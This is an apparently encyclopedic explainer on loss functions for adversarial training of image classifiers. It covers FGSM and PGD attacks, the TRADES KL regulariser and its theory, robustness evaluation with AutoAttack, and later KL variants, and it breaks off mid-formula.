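# Loss functions for adversarial training: regularising features, input gradients and output distributions

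## Adversarial training and where an extra loss term can act

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to withstand small input changes that an attacker has chosen to cause a mistake. During training, a search procedure looks for such changes against the current network, and the network then learns from the changed images with their correct labels. Many refinements leave this procedure largely alone and add a second term to the loss, the number that training reduces. The term may penalise differences between the network's outputs for the original and changed images, differences between its internal activations for the two, or the sensitivity of the loss to the pixels. Researchers hope that such a term makes the network harder to fool, but sometimes it only makes the network harder to test, and much of the literature is about telling these outcomes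 apart.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the weakness with simple arithmetic. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies $n$ pixel values by weights of average size $m$ and sums the results. An attacker can raise each value by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lower it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative, which increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$ even though each value still changes by only $\epsilon$, and $n$ is already 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

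The *perturbation budget*, $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker can change an image. Most work measures it with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no individual pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$ (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight levels. Researchers usually also assume that the attacker knows the network's weights and every detail of the defence, which they call the white-box setting. Carlini and colleagues concede that these assumptions are narrow and match real threats imperfectly, but argue that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

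### From pixels to loss

A classifier turns an image $x$ into a decision in stages. The pixels pass through many layers, and the activations of a late layer are the image's *features*, $h(x)$. A final linear layer converts the features into one score per class, the *logits* $z(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

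Training compares these probabilities with the correct label $y$ through the *cross-entropy* loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y(x) = -z_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

Cross-entropy is close to zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Suppose a hypothetical two-class network receives a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 2.2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the cross-entropy is 0.11. If a perturbation moves the logits to 1.0 and 1.4, the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.60, the prediction changes to "dog", and the cross-entropy rises to 0.91.

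The *input gradient*, $\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y)$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. It shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and how steeply. Attackers rely on it because the backpropagation that trains the network can compute it with little extra computation.

### The min–max objective and two attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form from which most later methods start:

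$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

For each training image $x$, the *inner maximisation* finds the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The *outer minimisation* then changes the weights $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. The perturbed image is $x' = x+\delta$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so every method approximates it. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

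$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack within the budget could raise it more, and the increase would be $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The loss is not linear, so *projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

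$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack takes steps that increase the loss. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps.

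Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not find perturbations with much higher loss. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with seven PGD steps per image and a budget of eight levels. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20.

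Gowal, Qin and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) that implementations usually treat the perturbation as a constant when updating the weights, so no gradient flows back through the search. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the shortcut works in practice, in that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

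One-step training takes far less computation than multi-step training, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation budget had no robustness to PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains why this can happen. A network can reach a low one-step training loss either because no damaging perturbation exists near the image or because the one-step attack has stopped finding the ones that do.

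### Adding a term

Plain adversarial training uses cross-entropy on $x'$ and nothing else. The methods with an added term minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \beta \cdot R$$

where $R$ is the regulariser and the weight $\beta$ sets how much it counts against the cross-entropy. $R$ can act at any stage between the pixels and the loss, and the choice of stage changes what the network has to hold still.

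On the output probabilities, the usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ lies from a distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are equal, and it becomes large when $Q$ gives little probability to a class that has high probability under $P$. Cross-entropy on a labelled image is a special case in which $P$ puts all its probability on the correct class. A KL regulariser replaces that fixed label with the network's output on another version of the image. The order of the arguments matters, so for the cat photograph the divergence is 0.55 with the clean output as $P$ and 0.75 with the adversarial output as $P$. The order varies between papers even when they describe TRADES, the best-known method that uses a KL term. Gowal and colleagues put the adversarial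 output first, whereas *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) puts the clean output first.

A term on the logits, typically a squared distance between $z(x)$ and $z(x')$, is stricter than a KL term in that it also penalises shifts that leave the probabilities unchanged, such as adding 5 to every logit. Terms on the features act earlier in the network. They penalise the distance between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, sometimes as a weighted sum over several layers, and so can penalise internal changes that the final layer would discard.

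A different kind of term acts on the input gradient. Some methods penalise the gradient's size, because a smaller gradient limits how much a one-step attack such as FGSM can increase the loss. Others penalise a change in its direction. *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of GradAlign, whose term is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy.

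Methods also differ in which image they use to compute cross-entropy. TRADES uses the clean image, so its loss never compares the label directly with the prediction on $x'$, and only the KL term trains the model for robustness. $\beta$ therefore controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack. *CAT* (2020) describes the same arrangement with the clean cross-entropy as the extra term. MART, a later method related to TRADES, computes cross-entropy on the adversarial image. The early FGSM training of Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the cross-entropy on both images and had no regulariser of this kind.

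The remaining choice is which attack to use in training. TRADES also uses the added term in the inner maximisation, to find the image whose output is furthest from the clean output, regardless of the label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, contrasts this with adversarial logit pairing, which generates $x'$ with an ordinary multi-step attack and then applies the penalty. MART also separates the attack from the penalty, since its attack raises standard cross-entropy, according to the formula in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022). When the attack and the penalty have different targets, training lowers $R$ at points that raise cross-entropy and may miss the points where $R$ is largest.

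| Method | Added term | Cross-entropy on | Training attack raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early FGSM training | none | clean and adversarial images | cross-entropy |
| Plain adversarial training | none | adversarial image | cross-entropy |
| TRADES | KL between output probabilities | clean image | the KL term |
| MART | weighted KL between output probabilities | adversarial image | cross-entropy |

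### Measuring robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines *robust accuracy* as the share that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this share exactly is intractable, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a poor attack can miss one.

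A robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack is named. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a single network with plain adversarial training has an accuracy of 82.57% on clean inputs, 63.93% under FGSM, 52.42% under PGD-20 and 48.77% under AutoAttack, a stronger test described below.

The gap can be much wider when a network has *gradient masking*, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as a condition in which the gradient at an image is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie, and lists it as still among the most common reasons why defences look effective and are later broken.

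Softmax alone can produce the effect. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision the same but moves the probability of the predicted class towards one. For correctly classified images, the gradient of the cross-entropy then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) made PGD work much better on one published CIFAR-10 model just by dividing its logits by a constant.

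Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on a form of masking. Plain adversarial training did not. They also listed warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats a multi-step one;
- an attack without gradients beats one with them;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
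- a larger budget does not raise the attacker's success;
- even an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.

Each sign is something that cannot happen if the gradient attack is doing its job.

*AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein built for this problem, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so poor tuning cannot weaken it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one raising cross-entropy and the other raising a ratio of logit differences that rescaling cannot affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four causes an error. Of 49 published models, 13 had robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below what their own papers reported. The largest difference between attacks was for a CIFAR-10 model, which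 kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% against the full set.

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry. Its standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have mostly zero input gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these designs tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness.

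*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarises the leaderboard's entries up to 2024. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% and 46.69%. The CIFAR-10 models average 7.59 points less clean accuracy than the same or similar architectures reach without adversarial training.

Methods with an added loss term also need this stricter testing. Gowal and colleagues trained a large MART model that scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. The literature synthesis *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

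## The KL term of TRADES

Plain adversarial training uses a single cross-entropy loss for two aims, getting the label right and keeping it right under attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, giving each aim its own term. They derived the second term, which became the KL term, by splitting the robust error of a two-class classifier into two parts and bounding each with a loss that gradient descent can reduce.

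### Splitting the robust error

Suppose a classifier computes one score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign, and the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The *natural error* $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the probability of a wrong sign on a clean input. The *robust error* $R_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the probability that at least one perturbation within the budget produces a wrong sign. Leaving the input alone is within the budget too, so every clean mistake counts as a robust mistake. The other robust mistakes are inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where $f$ changes sign. Their probability is the *boundary error* $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, and so

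$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

This identity is exact. Its two parts, natural error and boundary error, can conflict. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every strip correctly, so its natural error is 0. But every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a strip with the opposite label, so the classifier's boundary and robust errors are both 1. A classifier that always predicts positive has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0. It misclassifies half the inputs, so its natural and robust errors are both 1/2.

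The example relies on perturbations that change the true label, but the perturbations used on photographs don't. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that researchers choose perturbation budgets too small for people to notice. A human viewer is therefore both accurate and robust, so the task itself doesn't force a trade-off. They also found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrows as the labelled training set grows, which suggests that limited data causes much of the gap.

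The explanation applies even to linear regression with three weights. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and some third value, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). This input determines only the third weight, so the fit with the smallest norm sets the first two to zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest-norm solution makes each of them 0.5. The error in the first weight drops from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 0.5. If inputs have more than three times as much variance along the second direction as along the first, the clean error rises, even though every training target is correct.

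### From error counts to a loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise error counts directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the counts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each count with a surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the logistic loss, that falls smoothly as a prediction becomes more correct.

For the natural error they use an existing result on *classification-calibrated* losses. A loss has this property if, whenever one label is likelier than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Let $R_\phi(f)$ be the expected surrogate loss on clean inputs, and let a star mark the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Then there is a non-decreasing function $\psi$, which depends on the loss, such that

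$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big)$$

The boundary error takes two steps. The first drops the condition that the clean prediction is correct and counts every input near the boundary. This can only increase the count, and it removes the label. The second uses the fact that an input is near the boundary when some permitted $X'$ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product $f(X)f(X')$ negative. Since $\phi$ is at least 1 on negative arguments, it bounds that event from above. Adding the two bounds gives Theorem 3.1 of the paper:

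$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

$X'$ ranges over the budget around $X$. The constant $\lambda$ can be any positive number because it never changes the sign of the product. The training objective keeps the two surrogate terms, uses $\lambda$ to balance them, and drops $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity. In the toy example, a very large $\lambda$ leads towards the Bayes-optimal classifier and a very small one towards the constant classifier.

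Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound is tight in a worst-case sense. For any gap between 0 and 1 on the left-hand side, some data distribution, classifier and $\lambda$ bring the two sides arbitrarily close together, so no smaller bound of the same form can hold for all distributions and classifiers. However, the proof uses a distribution on two points where the positive label is more likely, and a classifier that predicts the negative label at both. The classifier's prediction never changes, so all the excess error is natural error, and a small enough $\lambda$ makes the second term almost vanish. The theorem is therefore not evidence that the second term closely follows the boundary error of a trained network.

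Zhang and colleagues also measured the slack by training a small network to separate the handwritten digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The bound exceeded the robust error by 0.0059 to 0.0068, depending on $\lambda$. The robust error itself was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the robust error. Zhang and colleagues call the differences very small, which is true in absolute terms.

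The theorems also assume exact expectations over the data and an exact inner maximisation, and they let the classifier be any measurable function. Most importantly, they cover only two classes.

### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL in practice

For more classes, Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with the cross-entropy, which they describe as a heuristic extension. Write $p$ for the softmax output on the clean image and $q$ for the output on the adversarial one. The loss becomes

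$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} \Big(-\sum_k p_k \log q_k\Big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ has moved from inside the surrogate to outside it, and $1/\lambda$ is now the regularisation weight $\beta$. The second term is the cross-entropy between two outputs of the same network, which splits into

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

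$H(p)$ is the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is before any attack. Implementations leave it out and compute only the KL divergence. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for PyTorch, defines the TRADES attack this way, and its source code uses the clean output as the reference distribution $p$. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, also states TRADES with a KL term and runs it with $\beta = 6$.

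The choice makes no difference to the attack, because $H(p)$ does not depend on $x'$ and the same perturbation maximises both versions. It does matter when the weights change. Take an image from a three-class problem whose true class comes first, with a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an adversarial prediction of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The KL divergence is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.208$$

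The clean cross-entropy is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.357$, so the TRADES loss at $\beta = 6$ is about $0.357 + 6 \times 0.208 \approx 1.61$. Plain adversarial training would give a loss of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ on the same pair.

The clean prediction has an entropy of about 0.80. If the second term were the full cross-entropy, the loss would be about 6.42, of which 4.81 would come from this entropy. A network that gave exactly the same output on both images would still have this 4.81 in its loss, and could reduce it only by becoming more confident on clean images. The KL term is zero whenever the two outputs are identical, however uncertain the prediction is.

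The KL form also loses an upper bound on the boundary error. Whenever an attack changes the most likely class, the cross-entropy between the two outputs is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so rescaling it gives such a bound. The KL divergence has no such minimum. If a two-class prediction moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the decision changes with a divergence of only 0.0008. The KL version used in practice therefore departs further from the theorem, although it is probably more sensible for ambiguous images.

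Zhang and colleagues note that one can swap the two outputs in the second term. In the example, the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, is about 0.234. It is larger than the original because it weights each class by its adversarial probability, which gives more weight to the second class, whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

The KL term does not use the label in either order. If the network gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on both images, it is wrong both times and the KL term is zero. Only the clean cross-entropy, about 1.61, then pushes the prediction towards the right class. This follows from the step in the derivation that dropped the condition that the clean prediction is correct.

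### Does minimising the loss minimise the robust error?

Theorem 3.1 bounds the robust error of any classifier that training produces, but it does not guarantee that the classifier with the lowest TRADES loss is also the most robust one available. This kind of guarantee is called *$H$-consistency*, where $H$ is the set of classifiers being considered, such as all networks of one architecture. A loss is $H$-consistent if, whenever a sequence of classifiers in $H$ approaches the lowest possible loss, its robust error also approaches the lowest value possible in $H$.

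Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* that TRADES lacks this property. Plain adversarial training lacks it too, because earlier work by some of the same researchers ruled out every loss that takes the worst case of a convex loss over the budget. The counterexample for TRADES uses linear classifiers in the plane with a weight vector of length 1, and an attacker who can move each input by a distance of 0.1. Two positive points lie at (0, −0.109) and (0.994, −0.109), and two negative points at their mirror images through the origin. The weight vector (0, −1) classifies every point correctly and leaves it 0.109 from the boundary, which is farther than the attacker can move it, so a perfectly robust classifier exists.

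The TRADES loss, however, keeps falling as points move further from the boundary, long after they are safe. If nearly all the data sit at the two far points, the loss is lowest for a weight vector close to (0.994, −0.109). The far points are then at a distance of 1 from the boundary, but the other two are only about 0.012 from it, within easy reach of the attacker. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this. The robust error in this example is small, though, because it equals the share of data at the two rare points, which the proof lets shrink towards zero. A second construction shows that the failure also occurs when no perfectly robust classifier exists.

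Awasthi and colleagues propose *smooth adversarial losses* instead. They write the adversarial loss as the clean loss plus the increase that the attack causes, and then bound the increase by the change in the logits. One version is

$$\sum_{k\ne y}\Phi\big(z_y(x)-z_k(x)\big) + \nu \max_{x'} \big\|\Delta z(x') - \Delta z(x)\big\|_2$$

where $\Phi$ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss, $\Delta z$ is the list of differences between the correct class's logit and each of the others, and $\nu$ is a weight. The structure is that of TRADES, with a clean loss and a worst-case change in the output, but the theory behind it covers many classes directly. For suitable $\Phi$ and $\nu$, the loss is an upper bound on a worst-case loss for which they prove a consistency guarantee. The cleanest form of that guarantee needs a problem where some classifier in $H$ is perfectly robust, which they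 consider realistic because large networks can fit the training and test sets together under attack.

The resulting algorithm, PSAL, had 1.3 to 1.7 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the well-tuned TRADES set-up of Gowal and colleagues, across three network sizes with three runs each. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.23 on the robust figures. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its robust advantage was 2.7 points under a 40-step PGD attack but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement is therefore in clean accuracy. The improvement is also hard to attribute to consistency itself, because PSAL changes both the clean loss and the quantity that the penalty measures, and the experiments use the squared distance instead of the distance in the formula.

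### The algorithm

For each batch of images, TRADES alternates between an attack on the KL term and a weight update on both terms.

1. Add a little Gaussian noise to each clean image: $x' = x + 0.001 \cdot \mathcal{N}(0, I)$.
2. Repeat $K$ times: take a signed gradient step that raises the KL term, then project back into the budget, $x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')))\big)$.
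3. Update the weights with the gradient of $\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$, averaged over the batch.

The first step adds noise because the KL divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and gives PGD no direction. An attack on ordinary cross-entropy can start at the clean image, since the label and the network's output almost never agree exactly. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one of the 255 colour levels. This is enough because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a very small gradient produces a full-sized step.

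On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and limited the perturbation to 0.031, just under 8/255. TRADES needs about as much computation as other multi-step adversarial training, which they estimate typically needs more than ten times as much as ordinary training.

In the third step, the gradient reaches the weights through both the clean and the adversarial outputs, so training can reduce the KL term by moving either prediction towards the other. Several later variants treat these two gradient paths differently.

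The two terms also matter at different times. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) showed this by replacing all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising each image. Plain adversarial training did not converge with any architecture, optimiser, perturbation budget or number of attack steps tested, but TRADES at $\beta = 6$ reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

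Their measurements of gradient size explain the difference. Early in training, the clean cross-entropy had a much larger gradient than the KL term, so the network memorised the clean images first. In roughly the first 25 epochs, clean accuracy began to rise while robust accuracy did not. The KL term's gradient then grew, and the network learned to give the same answers on the perturbed images. Plain adversarial training has no such easy first stage, and its gradients changed abruptly with small changes in the network's weights. When Dong and colleagues started plain adversarial training with clean cross-entropy and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss, it also converged when trained on random labels. The easier optimisation seems to come from the clean cross-entropy at least as much as from the KL term. With the true labels, both TRADES and plain adversarial training fitted the training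 set almost perfectly.

### What β trades, and how robust the result is

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and tested each trained network with PGD-20. Some of the results follow.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
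| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As $\beta$ increases, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Going from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points of robust accuracy and loses 5.3 of clean accuracy, with the last step, from 4 to 5, adding only 0.4 and losing 1.2. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to $\beta$ and recommend values from 1 to 10. That is fair for robust accuracy at the upper end of the table, but less so for clean accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

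For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a much larger network, WRN-34-10, at $\beta = 6$. Its clean accuracy was 84.92% and its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.61%. The earlier model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack, so TRADES gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the earlier method, it reached 85.49% clean and 47.66% robust accuracy, so the lower clean accuracy does not account for the gain. Training details may account for part of it, since Dong and colleagues, citing later work on overfitting, describe the two methods as performing similarly. TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against almost 2,000 submissions. The organisers ranked entries by the size of the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification, and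 the TRADES entry led the runner-up by 11.41%.

Zhang and colleagues released the CIFAR-10 model with its code and invited others to attack it. Their repository lists the results for the same set of weights:

| Attack on the released CIFAR-10 model | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.06 |
| PGD-20 | 56.61 |
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 56.43 |
| AutoAttack | 53.08 |
| EWR-PGD, the strongest attack listed | 52.92 |

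PGD-20 thus overstated the model's robustness by about 3.5 points. Using fifty times as many steps closed only 0.2 points of that gap, so the gap was due to the type of attack rather than its length. The best entry after AutoAttack lowered the figure by less than 0.2 points, so about 53% is a fairly solid estimate for this model.

On the released MNIST model, trained for a budget of 0.3, PGD with 1,000 steps left accuracy at 95.60%, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 92.58%. Athalye and colleagues listed a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Some TRADES runs on other datasets mask gradients far more severely.

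### Training on images without labels

The KL term compares two outputs of the same network, so it applies to any image, labelled or not. Takeru Miyato and colleagues had already used this property in *virtual adversarial training*, the forerunner of TRADES, which they designed for partly labelled datasets. "Virtual" refers to the network's own prediction, which replaces the missing label. Their method searches for the small perturbation that most changes the output distribution, as measured by KL divergence, and penalises that change.

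Virtual adversarial training searches for its perturbation differently from TRADES. It starts with a random direction, computes the gradient of the KL divergence a short way along it, and rescales that gradient to a fixed Euclidean length, typically after a single round. This is enough to find a direction in which the prediction is sensitive. The method aimed mainly to improve accuracy on clean images with few labels, whereas TRADES uses a multi-step attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget and aims at robustness to such attacks. Zhang and colleagues also gave a bound on the robust error for TRADES, which they say virtual adversarial training lacked.

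The TRADES paper noted that extra unlabelled images would improve the estimate of the KL term, and in 2019 several groups developed this idea into *robust self-training*. An ordinary classifier is first trained on the labelled images and then assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled ones. A second network trains adversarially on both sets. With the TRADES loss, a wrong provisional label distorts the clean cross-entropy but does not affect the KL term.

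Raghunathan and colleagues argue that robust self-training addresses the cause of the trade-off they identified. In their regression example, the extra input made the fit worse in a direction where the ordinary fit had been right. Unlabelled inputs show which directions vary most in the data, and robust self-training keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's in those directions. They proved that for linear regression without noise, it achieves the best possible robust error and a clean error no higher than the ordinary fit's. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled images from Tiny Images, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled set they tried. The gains were largest for small labelled sets, where plain adversarial training had reduced clean accuracy the most.

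## Variants of the KL term

The KL term of TRADES pulls the network's predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy together, moving each by a different amount. Most later variants change those amounts, either for every image or mainly for the images the network gets wrong. A smaller group replaces the KL divergence with another distance.

### One term, two gradients

Write $z$ and $p$ for the logits and probabilities on the clean image, and $z'$ and $q$ for those on the adversarial one. Differentiating $D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to each set of logits gives

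$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - D\Big)$$

The first expression has the same form as the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, with the clean prediction in place of the label. The values below are for the earlier three-class example, in which the first class is correct.

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
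|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient on the adversarial logit | −0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Gradient on the clean logit | 0.246 | −0.225 | −0.021 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. On the adversarial image, this raises the correct class's logit and lowers the second class's, which is the purpose of the term. On the clean image, it does the opposite and pulls a correct prediction towards the wrong class.

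The clean cross-entropy counteracts this, but at $\beta = 6$ the KL term outweighs it on this image. The cross-entropy gradient on the clean logits is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), while six times the KL gradient is about (1.47, −1.35, −0.13). If the clean logits could change independently, they would move away from the correct class. But the same weights produce the clean and adversarial logits, and the loss gradient pushes the correct class's adversarial logit up with a magnitude of 1.8. A weight change that raises the correct class's logit equally in both outputs therefore still lowers the loss. Even so, the KL gradient on the clean logits is probably one reason a large $\beta$ reduces clean accuracy.

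### KL as squared error plus cross-entropy

The gradient on the clean logits has another form, which compares classes in pairs:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]$$

Each bracket measures how much the attack changes the gap between two logits. In the example, the gap between classes 1 and 2 is 1.25 on the clean image and −0.22 on the adversarial one. The difference of 1.48 has weight $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ and contributes 0.207. Classes 1 and 3 contribute the remaining 0.039.

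This looks like the gradient of a weighted squared error, and Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that it is one. They showed that the KL divergence has the same gradients as

$$\frac{a}{4}\sum_{j,k} \mathrm{sg}(p_j p_k)\big[(z_j - z_k) - \mathrm{sg}(z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; b\sum_k \mathrm{sg}(p_k)\log q_k$$

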